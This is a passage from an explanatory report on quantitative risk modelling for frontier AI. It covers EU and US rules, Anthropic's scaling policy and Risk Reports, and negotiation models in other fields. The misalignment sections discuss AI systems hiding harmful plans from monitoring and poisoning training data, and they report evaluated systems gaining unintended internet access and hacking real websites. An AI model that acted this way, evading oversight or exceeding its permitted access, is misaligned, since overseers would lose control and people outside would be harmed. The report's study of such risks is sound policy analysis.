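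On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI systems in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' statements, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Tests there would measure only what a system can do, so the Office would still need a risk model to estimate harm from the results.

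### One estimate on its way through the EU procedure

As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer wants to release a system that is very good at finding software flaws. In one of the developer's scenarios, a criminal group locks the computers of a European water company. The developer estimates that without its system there would be 20 such attempts a year, that 5% would succeed, and that each success would cause €50 million of harm. It then repeats the estimate for different versions of the release.

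| Version | Attempts a year | Success rate | Expected harm a year | Added by the system | Added, with safety margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System not released | 20 | 5% | €50 million | – | – |
| Full abilities, no safeguards | 30 | 10% | €150 million | €100 million | €150 million |
| Safeguards, open to everyone | 24 | 6% | €72 million | €22 million | €33 million |
| Safeguards, hacking tools for vetted users only | 21 | 5.5% | €58 million | €8 million | €12 million |

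The safety margin multiplies the added harm by 1.5 because the company's last assessment was a third too low. The company's framework caps the added harm from this scenario at €30 million a year.

The estimate first matters inside the company. The Code asks signatories to divide responsibility for risk among four roles, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. One way to comply is to put risk assessments under an executive who does not also run research or product development. In this example, the head of product wants to offer the system to everyone because €22 million is below the cap. The executive in charge of the assessment replies that the safety margin raises the figure to €33 million, which is above the cap. Under Measure 4.2, the company can't go ahead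 with that version. It restricts the hacking tools to vetted users, repeats the assessment and gets €12 million.

If the company had used a verbal scale and defined "moderate" as €10 million to €50 million, both versions would have received the same label and the head of product would probably have won. But the numerical cap is only as good as the company's reasons for choosing it. If the company had set it at €40 million, the open version would have passed, and the AI Office has published no figure of its own that it could use to object.

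The company then sends the estimate to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must include the results of the company's risk modelling, its assumptions and uncertainties, its reasons for calling the risk acceptable, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards (the second and fourth rows of the table). It is due only by the time the system goes on the market, so the Office doesn't approve the release beforehand. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim report at once. The interim report must contain the justification but can leave out the modelling results, so officials could see the company's conclusion before the estimate that supports it.

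Once regulators have the estimate, they can test it. Suppose the Office runs its own evaluation, finds that criminals could easily pass the vetting, and puts the success rate at 8% instead of 5.5%. The expected harm rises to €84 million, of which the system adds €34 million. That is above the company's cap even without a safety margin. The Office could demand the evidence for the 5.5% or request stronger vetting. The two sides would disagree about one number, and further tests could help settle it. If the company had reported only that the risk was "moderate", the Office would have had to reconstruct the company's reasoning before disputing it.

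The estimate can change a decision again after release. The company must state in its report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. Suppose one condition is more than 25 attempts in a year, and police forces count 18 in the first six months, when the estimate implied ten or eleven. If the estimate were right and attempts occurred independently, a count that high would occur only about 2% of the time. The company should therefore revise its estimate without waiting for the 26th attempt. Both the threshold and this comparison depend on someone counting the attempts, including those that fail. For its most capable systems, the company would normally have to send the Office an updated report every six months anyway. If an attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted a water supply, and the company had reason to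 suspect that its system was involved, it would have to report this within two days.

### State laws in the United States

California took a similar approach in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Policymakers risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315).

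California still has to decide many details, including which companies to cover, how detailed their published frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. The detail in the frameworks matters for risk modelling because outsiders can build a model from a company's scenarios and assumptions, even if the company has not built one itself, but can do much less with a promise to manage catastrophic risks responsibly.

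Incident reports could supply the data that SaferAI's modellers found hardest to get, which is how often attacks succeed. The register would have to include failed attacks. If three AI-assisted attacks succeed and 47 fail, the success rate is 6%, but that rate can't be calculated from a register that lists only the three successes. Officials who keep only the most severe reports would lose most of this information. In the EU, signatories must describe the chain of events that led to a serious incident and any related patterns they have detected, such as data on near misses. A modeller could use such a description to check the branches of an event tree. California could ask for the same, but it would then have to read many more reports of near misses.

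### A size of harm without a probability

In October 2026, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill that would give the federal government a much stronger power, letting it block the release of a system that it finds to "imminently risk" killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report. Developers would also have to test their systems, publish the findings and let independent evaluators in regularly. The bill's prospects are uncertain because President Trump's administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight.

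The figures of 50 people and $1 billion define how large a harm must be, but not how likely. Almost any capable system has some chance of contributing to a billion-dollar cyberattack, so the government could block almost any release if any chance were enough. It could block almost none if officials had to be nearly certain of the harm. The word "imminently" suggests that the harm must be close in time, but it doesn't set a required probability, since a harm that would happen soon can still be unlikely.

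A risk curve could give officials the missing number. To use invented figures, suppose that without a new system there would be 40 serious cyberattacks a year, of which one in 2,000 would cost more than $1 billion. That makes an average of 0.02 such attacks a year, or about a 2% chance of at least one. If the system raised the number of attacks to 60 and the share of very costly ones to one in 1,000, the chance would be 5.8% over a year, or 0.5% over a month. Somebody would still have to decide whether 5.8% a year or 0.5% a month is an imminent risk, and whether to count the whole risk or only the 3.8 percentage points that the system adds. Congress could write these choices into the law. Otherwise, officials would have to make them during a dispute with a developer whose product they are holding up.

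### Asking insurers to price a disaster

Insurers usually estimate losses from past claims, which don't exist for an AI catastrophe. They had the same problem with terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, and Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Under it, certain insurers must offer businesses cover against terrorism, and the federal government pays most losses above a set level. Since 2016 the US Treasury has run an annual "data call", in which it describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose doing the same for AI.

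The Treasury writes one detailed scenario a year. In the 2026 version, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malicious software at about the same time. Insurers receive the coordinates of the crash, the kinds of buildings affected and an assumption that the cloud service returns within 168 hours. They work out their losses and who would pay them. In an invented example, an insurer with $400 million of losses might have to bear the first $100 million and a fifth of the rest, leaving $240 million to the government. A separate company collects the answers and passes them to the Treasury in aggregated, anonymous form.

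All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. By one estimate, more than 700 companies took part that year, compared with 57 in a 2023 scenario exercise held by the insurance market Lloyd's. Since every company prices the same event, the Treasury can add up their losses without guessing how one company's bad year relates to another's. The whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so an AI version would be very cheap if its costs were similar.

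Of the three parts of Kaplan and Garrick's risk triplet, the Treasury supplies the scenario and the insurers supply the damage, but nobody supplies the probability. In one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. If the yearly chance of such an attack is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $240 million a year, and if it is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $2.4 million. A government would need to know which probability is closer to the truth to decide how much to spend on prevention.

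This also weakens one of the arguments for the plan. Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to play down the least plausible catastrophes and so calm exaggerated fears. But insurers in a data call have to accept the scenario they are given. If officials wrote an absurd one, insurers would still return a dollar figure, which might make the scenario look more credible. The Treasury could also ask for a probability, but insurers would have no better basis for one than other forecasters.

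Carpenter and colleagues take more seriously the objection that an AI catastrophe could be global, with one disaster setting off others, and therefore too large for an exercise built around one attack in one place. They answer that much of the damage would be of a familiar kind. This is persuasive for misuse, since a cloud provider's customers lose about the same amount from a 168-hour outage whether a person or an AI system wrote the malicious software. The existing data calls may therefore contain useful estimates of harm per successful attack for some AI scenarios, and a developer in the EU could use them for the severity half of its risk estimate. The developer would still have to work out how much its system adds to the number of attacks and their chance of success.

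The answer is much weaker for loss of control, because an insurer has no comparable event to price and may not survive to pay the claims. Carpenter and colleagues argue that writing the scenarios would be worthwhile even if the loss estimates were poor, because officials who have to describe a disaster in detail tend to notice what could prevent it. For instance, a Treasury official who had to specify how long a runaway AI system stays active would first have to find out who could switch it off.

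## How AI developers use quantitative estimates in their own decisions

European and Californian law largely let developers choose how much risk is acceptable, so the rules for deciding whether to release a model are mostly in the companies' own frontier safety frameworks. Few of the many numbers in these frameworks describe harm or its probability. Touzet and colleagues, who cite documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, found that published risk estimates largely measure only what a system can do. Anthropic publishes both its rules and long explanations of the judgements it makes under them, so outsiders can follow its reasoning from threshold to decision.

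### The numbers in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | Figures in it | Words left to interpret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | None | "significantly help" |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse; skills that perhaps a few hundred specialists have | "functionally substitute" for those specialists |
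| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | None | "plausible" sabotage; "substantially higher odds" of catastrophe |
| Automated research | Cost within five times that of human staff, or progress at twice the earlier rate | "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause |

One of the four thresholds gives a rough size of harm, and none gives a probability. Yet once a system crosses the first threshold, Anthropic wants developers to show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, which is a claim about probability. Two people could agree that a system raises the yearly chance of an attack from 0.3% to 0.4% and still disagree about whether that is significant. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a system has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It therefore asks for a strong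 argument, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good one.

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons settles the baseline, which is one of the hardest parts of any risk limit. Anthropic compares what a team could do using its system with what the team could do if the best AI available were still that of 2023, so a competitor's later reckless release doesn't make Anthropic's next system look harmless.

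The most exact figure is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is a doubling of the normal rate of progress. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and use it three times as efficiently, the yearly improvement is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If Anthropic observed a 30-fold improvement, the rate would be about 1.5 times normal (ln 30 / ln 9), well short of the threshold. Anyone with the data could check this calculation, but it has no direct connection to harm. Anthropic chose the threshold because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers quickly, and nobody has estimated how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when progress doubles.

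### Deriving an uplift cut-off from a limit on harm

A developer could replace "significantly help" in a risk threshold with a multiple. Anthropic has set cut-offs of this kind for its biological uplift trials, although the threshold in its current policy doesn't include one. To derive such a cut-off, the developer needs a limit on harm and an estimate of the harm without AI.

Suppose the limit is 1,000 additional expected deaths a year from lone attackers with biological weapons. The bioterrorism model discussed earlier put the yearly probability of such an epidemic at 0.15% before any help from AI, and implied about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. That makes 2,100 expected deaths a year. If AI multiplies the attackers' chance of success by u and changes nothing else, then

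added deaths per year = 2,100 × (u − 1)

and the system reaches the limit when u is about 1.5. If safeguards prevented nine tenths of this added harm, the cut-off would rise to about 5.8. It would also rise to 5.8, without any safeguards, if the baseline risk were ten times lower than the model estimated. A developer that publishes a cut-off should therefore publish the baseline and the assumed safeguards along with it. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a high cut-off reflects good protection or an optimistic view of terrorism.

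Measuring u is difficult too. In an uplift trial, participants attempt a safe substitute for part of the task, some with the AI system and others without it. If five of ten people succeed with AI and two of ten without it, the measured uplift is 2.5. With groups this small, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 10, so the result is compatible with no uplift and with an uplift above either cut-off. The developer has to decide beforehand what it will do with such a result. If it blocks a release only when the trial shows that uplift exceeds the cut-off, it will almost always go ahead after a small trial. It could instead require the trial to show that uplift is below the cut-off, which would give it a reason to pay for a larger one.

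Even a large trial covers only part of an attack. Participants who plan twice as well may still fail in the laboratory, in which case the trial overstates u. But the formula leaves out part of the harm if AI also encourages more people to attempt an attack.

### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its systems every three to six months. Its staff must assess the risk that remains after safeguards for each type of threat, judge the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The August 2026 *Risk Report* covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the main threats do not include cyberattacks. Anthropic's overall judgement therefore also excludes the area with the most data to support estimates.

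The assessment of misalignment has the structure of a formal risk model. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It then separates misalignment that it already knows about from two unknown kinds, one that would affect a system's behaviour in a wide range of situations ("pervasive") and one that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each of the three,

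expected harm = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This resembles SaferAI's product of four factors, but Anthropic states its main claims in words rather than numbers. It describes harm from known misalignment as "low", unknown severe pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

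Words like these are hard to multiply. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and assume that safeguards would fail to prevent 30% of the harm, while another might assume 5% and 50%. The first calculates an expected harm of 0.3% of the potential total and the second 2.5%, more than eight times as much, although both accepted the same claims. A company could reduce this ambiguity by defining its terms. Touzet and colleagues point to the UK's National Risk Register, which uses standard scoring categories for likelihood and impact so that officials can compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

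Anthropic concluded that its claims about the main pathways imply a "very low" risk of catastrophe from misalignment, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Its rating in February was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Raising the rating was reasonable if the rating stands for expected harm, which tends to grow with uncertainty, as in the reactor example. thezvi notices a simpler reason, which is that Anthropic separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts.

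A verbal rating can also stay the same while the risk changes. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible" for the systems deployed in summer 2025. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible". This wording would fit whether the risk had stayed the same or grown tenfold.

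Between Risk Reports, Anthropic partly relies on comparing new models with its other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 bases its overall conclusion on the finding that the model does not surpass the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly compares that model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. This approach saves work and is sensible if the first assessment was sound. However, any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5, so the two favourable ratings provide little more evidence than one.

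Outside reviewers have accepted some of Anthropic's conclusions while disputing the reasoning or the thresholds. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's systems had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The threshold doesn't measure harm, so systems can cross it while catastrophic risk remains low.

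Indicators of the pace of AI progress can disagree. According to thezvi, an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general index of capability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, a lead he equates to about a month of progress. Anthropic has to decide which measure matters more, and neither score converts into a probability of harm.

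### Who accepts the risk

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the company relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument that its systems add relatively little to the danger competitors' systems already create.

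The executives' judgement of absolute risk therefore affects who approves the report. The two executives can approve it on their own if they consider the risk low. If they consider it high and rely on the marginal argument that others are going ahead, they also need the board and the Trust. Outside review also depends partly on Anthropic's own judgement. It is compulsory if Anthropic concludes that a system has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report also omits important information. The Trust can require a review too, though thezvi notes that it did not do so for the August report. Anthropic can seek review in other cases, and has done so. But unless the Trust steps in, the company can avoid a compulsory review by concluding that its systems have not crossed the threshold.

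Anthropic's procedure for Risk Reports has no numerical limits. If a risk estimate rises from "very low" to "low", the procedure doesn't require a delay, an extra safeguard or a different decision-maker. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a system reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company dropped this promise in the third version, arguing that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it still promises to delay if it has a highly capable system and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

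The remaining test is whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's February Risk Report describes the benefits of the company being a leading AI company in about four pages, including safer practices that others could adopt and better public information about AI. The overall risk assessment and its comparison with those benefits take less than one page, though much of the reasoning comes earlier in the report. Because the report gives no probability of catastrophe, nobody can weigh that probability against benefits such as informing the public, and an executive who believes strongly in the company's mission could accept almost any risk that still counts as "low".

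Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised two before the August report, and thezvi worries that the new definition for biological weapons covers only systems that substitute for scarce experts, and not those that make such weapons easier to develop in other ways. He expects developers to change or get around a threshold if a system crosses it but seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a system seems dangerous without crossing it. If he is right, the thresholds mainly reflect the judgement of whoever is in charge. That may work well while those people are careful, but commitments are most useful when commercial pressure makes people less careful.

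### Where a risk model fits in a safety case

Anthropic's assessment of misalignment also resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It supports a conclusion about the overall risk with claims, which rest on smaller claims and ultimately on evidence. A risk model can supply the probability for one of these claims, but the safety case still has to show why that probability applies and why the claims together are enough to support the conclusion.

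One of Anthropic's claims is that a misaligned system would probably be caught before it caused a catastrophe, because it would have to attempt or at least plan harmful actions many times. Suppose that monitoring catches any one attempt with a probability of 10%, and that success takes 30 attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance of being caught, the probability of catching at least one is

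1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If monitoring software has a 10% chance of detecting a certain type of behaviour each time an AI system attempts it, and detections are independent, the probability of detecting at least one attempt rises with the number of attempts. But if the software either recognises this type of behaviour every time or never does, and there is a 10% chance that it does, the probability remains 10% however many attempts the system makes. The arithmetic in the risk model is correct under either assumption, so the safety case has to provide evidence about which is closer to reality, for instance from staged attempts of different types.

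Anthropic's experience gives some reason to doubt that a developer with many chances to detect a problem will detect it. thezvi points out that Anthropic's systems had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic did not notice until a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI. The failure was in monitoring one evaluation, and the systems were apparently not hiding anything, so it doesn't establish how often Anthropic would miss deliberate sabotage.

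Touzet and colleagues argue that risk models should feed into safety cases and that neither can replace the other. A safety case isn't normally meant to list every route to harm or estimate how likely and severe each one is, so it can be convincing about the routes it covers and still miss another. Anthropic lists eight pathways for misalignment, such as poisoning the training data of future systems, and claims that the list is sufficient. thezvi replies that the company's handling of eight dangers it had prepared for is little evidence of how it would handle one it had not.

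The more basic objection to safety cases is that developers write them to persuade. A developer with a product ready for release knows which conclusion it needs, and can select evidence that supports it and stop looking for problems once the argument seems complete. A developer can also choose a convenient probability, but explicit numbers make such choices easier to challenge. A critic can replace the 10% in the monitoring example with 2% and see that the chance of catching an attempt falls from 96% to 45%.

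Other remedies address the author's incentives. In its policy, Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and asks colleagues to look for gaps and weaknesses in the draft. For the pilot report, Bowman and colleagues published one review by two Anthropic employees and another by METR. A company could go further by paying a separate team to write the strongest case against release and giving both documents to the people who decide. Those people would then rely less on a single author to describe the uncertainties fairly. How useful any such review is depends partly on the reviewers' independence and access to evidence.

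### What a model is good for when there is no limit

A developer without a risk threshold still has to decide what to fix first. Even rough estimates can help, because ranking safeguards often requires less precision than comparing an estimate with a fixed limit.

The Next Web reports that over eleven months Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. Suppose a hypothetical filter stops 95% of the dangerous requests it screens but doesn't cover 2% of traffic. If dangerous requests are equally common in all traffic, 6.9% of them get through (5% of the covered ones and all of the uncovered ones). Covering the remaining traffic would reduce this to 5%. Improving the filter to stop 97% without closing the gap would achieve almost the same result, at 4.9%. Closing the gap is probably much cheaper than training a better filter. It would help less if contractors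 were far less likely than other users to make dangerous requests, so the company would want to estimate that next.

Developers can also use a risk model to identify which evaluation is worth running. Anthropic's first claim about misalignment is that its systems are unlikely to be able to conceal harmful plans or actions from the company's oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims about misalignment would fail if this one were false. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the first claim has a 90% chance of being true.

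| | Claim true (90%) | Claim false (10%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of pervasive misalignment | 1% | 10% |
| Share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent | 30% | 90% |
| Product | 0.3% | 9% |

The weighted average of the two products is about 1.2%, and more than three quarters of it comes from the case where the first claim is false, which has a 10% chance. Averaging each row separately and then multiplying would give only about 0.7%, because misalignment is more likely in the case where safeguards work worst.

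With these figures, making the safeguards twice as effective in the left-hand column would lower the average only from about 1.2% to 1.0%. A better test of whether systems can conceal their plans could change the estimate much more. If it raised confidence in the first claim to 98%, the average would fall to about 0.5%. If it showed that the claim was false, the estimate would rise to 9%, and the company would have a strong reason to restrict the system. Although the test wouldn't itself make the system safer, it could change what the company does with the system, which is reason enough to run it before another benchmark that wouldn't affect the decision.

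## Shared models in international assessment and negotiation

Unlike a company, negotiating governments have no chief executive who can end an argument about a risk estimate by making the decision, and each has reason to distrust a rival's estimate. Even so, negotiators have sometimes worked from a shared computer model, most famously in talks on seabed mining and acid rain.

### What a seabed mine could afford to pay

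In the 1970s, diplomats at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea had to decide what companies should pay to mine metal-rich nodules from the deep ocean floor, which no country owns. Developing countries wanted a large share of the proceeds, while the industrial countries whose companies hoped to mine wanted low charges. Nobody had run a commercial mine of this kind, so neither side could cite financial records from one.

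J. D. Nyhart and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a model of the technology and its costs. It estimated that one typical site would require an investment of about $500 million and cost roughly $100 million a year to run. A user could enter a proposed set of charges and see what return the mining company would earn.

The timing of a charge turned out to matter as much as its size. In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury recount that India proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States proposed no initial fee. Companies would have had to pay India's fee five years before a mine earned anything. Suppose the mine would then bring in $200 million a year for 20 years and investors need a 15% return (both figures are invented). If the whole investment of $500 million falls at the start of production, the yearly surplus of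 $100 million is worth about $626 million at that date, which is $126 million more than the investment. But $60 million spent five years earlier would have grown to $121 million at 15%, so the fee would take up nearly all of the gain. If the company instead paid $15 million a year during production, the international authority would collect $300 million and the company would keep $32 million of the gain. The authority would have to wait for its money, and would lose some of it if the mine failed.

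According to Fisher and Ury, the Indian delegate reconsidered after seeing what the fee would do. The Americans, who had relied mostly on information from mining companies, also reconsidered after learning that a mine could afford some initial fee. *The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) describes this as one of the main services a model can provide, because negotiators can say that the analysis convinced them instead of conceding to an opponent.

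Tommy Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who chaired the talks on these payments, reported that the financial experts could not have continued without an agreed set of assumptions. They accepted MIT's assumptions partly because its model did not appear to have been built to gain an advantage in the negotiation. The model assumed American taxes and included little about the financial terms of a future treaty. It was only partly independent of the talks, though, because an early description mentioned negotiators among its possible users.

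The model helped negotiators settle the payment terms, but the United States still rejected the treaty. Kikugawa (2009) follows the talks from the 1980 draft through this rejection to a final agreement in 1994. The American objections went well beyond the charges and included who would control seabed mining and whether companies would have to share their technology. The 1994 agreement set aside most of the detailed payment terms that the negotiators had worked out with the model's help. Sebenius had warned in 1982 that a model may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values or ideologies clash.

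The International Seabed Authority, which administers the treaty's mining rules, later had to design the payments again and asked MIT for another model. This time it invited governments and others to comment on the assumptions, and *Report to the International Seabed Authority* (Kirchain, Roth and colleagues, 2020) reviews their answers. A comparison published by the International Seabed Authority (2022) covers MIT's model alongside models from a Chinese university and the German economics ministry. The analysts did not have access to the Chinese model, so its builders filled in a data template and answered the analysts' questions. This approach is less transparent than sharing a model, but it allowed a party to take part without handing over its software.

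### Which country should cut its sulphur

Sulphur dioxide from power stations and factories causes acid rain, often in a different country from the one that emitted it. In 1985, European governments agreed to cut their emissions by 30% each. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they did so without an integrated model. By the early 1990s, they were planning to raise the uniform cut to 60%.

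The alternative came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna. IIASA began work in 1983 on a model called RAINS, which connects each country's emissions, and the cost of reducing them, to the places where the wind carries the sulphur. In simplified form,

sulphur landing on place j = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ × Eᵢ

where Eᵢ is the amount that country i emits and aᵢⱼ is the share of it that lands on place j. Negotiators could enter a set of emissions and look at the effects up to 40 years ahead. They could also work in the other direction, by setting a target and having the software search for the cheapest cuts that would meet it. The targets came to rest on "critical loads", the amount of acid an ecosystem can take each year without long-term damage. Soil formed from limestone can neutralise a lot of acid, and soil formed from granite much less.

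Suppose two countries each emit a million tonnes of sulphur a year. Half of country A's sulphur lands on a region of sensitive lakes, and A can cut emissions for €200 a tonne. A tenth of country B's sulphur lands there, and B's cuts cost €1,000 a tonne. If both cut by 60%, the lakes receive 360,000 tonnes less, at a total cost of €720 million. If A alone cuts by 72%, the lakes get the same reduction for €144 million. These figures are invented, and real costs per tonne rise as a country cuts more. The second plan saves €576 million overall, but A pays €24 million more than under the first and B pays nothing.

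Negotiators found targeted cuts hard to accept because a uniform cut looks fair, while targeted cuts can put some countries' industries at a disadvantage. Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, recall that negotiators slowly changed their minds as sample calculations showed them how much a uniform cut would waste. In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse a range of scenarios. In one, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical load fell to 7%, from 30% in 1990. With minor changes, that scenario became the basis of the Second Sulphur Protocol, which 33 governments signed in Oslo in 1994 (35 according to IIASA's *The RAINS Model*). Hordijk and Amann put the saving over equal cuts at several billion euros a year.

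Both of them led the work on RAINS, so they are not neutral judges of its importance. They point out that Europe's sulphur emissions fell by more than 60% in 20 years, but they attribute part of the reduction to changes in the energy supply, and some of it would have happened without a protocol. The change in the form of the agreement is better evidence of the model's influence. Governments that had promised equal cuts in 1985 accepted unequal cuts nine years later that followed a scenario IIASA had computed.

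Hordijk and Amann attribute the model's acceptance largely to who built it and how. The researchers came from many countries, and scientific organisations in both the East and the West funded the institute, IIASA. They say the results would have aroused suspicion if only Russians or only Swedes had built RAINS. IIASA also reviewed the input data with individual countries and later put it online. Klimont's *GAINS Model Principles and Applications*, which concerns the successor to RAINS, includes among its lessons that trust in scientific results takes time to build and that a cost-effective plan will always have to address questions about fairness.

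### California's oil platforms

The MTAIR team, which turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, cites a domestic precedent for its approach. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a decades-long impasse over what to do with the oil platforms off Santa Barbara. The 22 organisations involved included oil companies, fishermen, environmental groups and public agencies. According to the paper, a decision model led 20 of them to agree on one plan, which the state legislature then enacted almost unanimously as AB 2503.

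Published accounts of the project support a more modest story. *A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms* (Henrion, Bernstein and Swamy, 2015) describes the model, a software tool called PLATFORM that was one part of a larger study for the state. The main choice was between removing a platform completely and cutting it off 85 feet below the surface, leaving the rest in place. Users could set their own weights for objectives such as cost and the effect on marine life. The Ocean Science Trust, which managed the study and completed it in June 2010, reports only that the legislature altered AB 2503 to reflect some of the major findings. The study therefore influenced the law, but the Trust does not report that the law adopted a plan produced by the model. The figure of 20 out of 22 comes from the MTAIR account. The MTAIR team used and recommends Analytica,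 which is made by Henrion's employer, Lumina Decision Systems, so confirmation from one of the 22 organisations would be more convincing.

The law, signed in September 2010, allows California to take ownership of decommissioned platforms in federal waters and leave them as artificial reefs, but it did not decide the future of any particular platform. *A costing model for offshore decommissioning in California* explains that each choice would still depend partly on the relative cost of the two options. In 2015 Henrion and colleagues were still describing all 27 platforms as nearing the end of their economic lives. An organisation can support a law that allows reefs in general and still oppose a reef at one site. If the model did bring 20 organisations together, it helped them agree to permit reefs, which is much easier than agreeing on what to do with a particular platform.

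Such cases are also hard to learn from because people seldom write up the models that negotiators ignored. Sebenius examined only four cases, and the most detailed accounts tend to come from the people who built the tools. Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, list 15 ways in which models can help negotiators, from establishing a common set of data to resolving disputes after an agreement. They present the list as hypotheses, not research findings. They also recommend that the parties build a model together, so that people expose their unrealistic private assumptions and feel some ownership of the result. That may be good advice, but the seabed and acid rain negotiators instead adopted models that outsiders had built, and then questioned the models' assumptions and data.

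### Many models and one assessment

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, assesses published research and has no climate model of its own. Research groups around the world build the models, run them on common scenarios and publish the results. IPCC authors use "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" to mean at least 90%. Government representatives approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for their governments to disown it later.

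Critics say the search for consensus makes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change too cautious. Their standard example is its 2007 report, which projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists could not yet model it well. The panel stated this omission, but a planner who read 59 centimetres as the worst case would have underestimated the danger.

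A consensus-based AI assessment would be prone to the same error. Experts agree least about loss of control, so it would be the first risk to drop out of any agreed estimate, although it includes some of the worst outcomes. One remedy would be to publish both the agreed range and a separate range for what it leaves out, and to name those who hold each view.

The IPCC's method also needs several independent models of the same thing, and AI has few. SaferAI's cyber models estimate yearly harm, the Carlsmith models estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, and the biological forecasts concern epidemics above a certain size. An international panel could make future work easier to compare by publishing a few standard scenarios, with a fixed period and unit of harm, and inviting research groups to estimate the risk in each.

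### How the AI bodies treat likelihood

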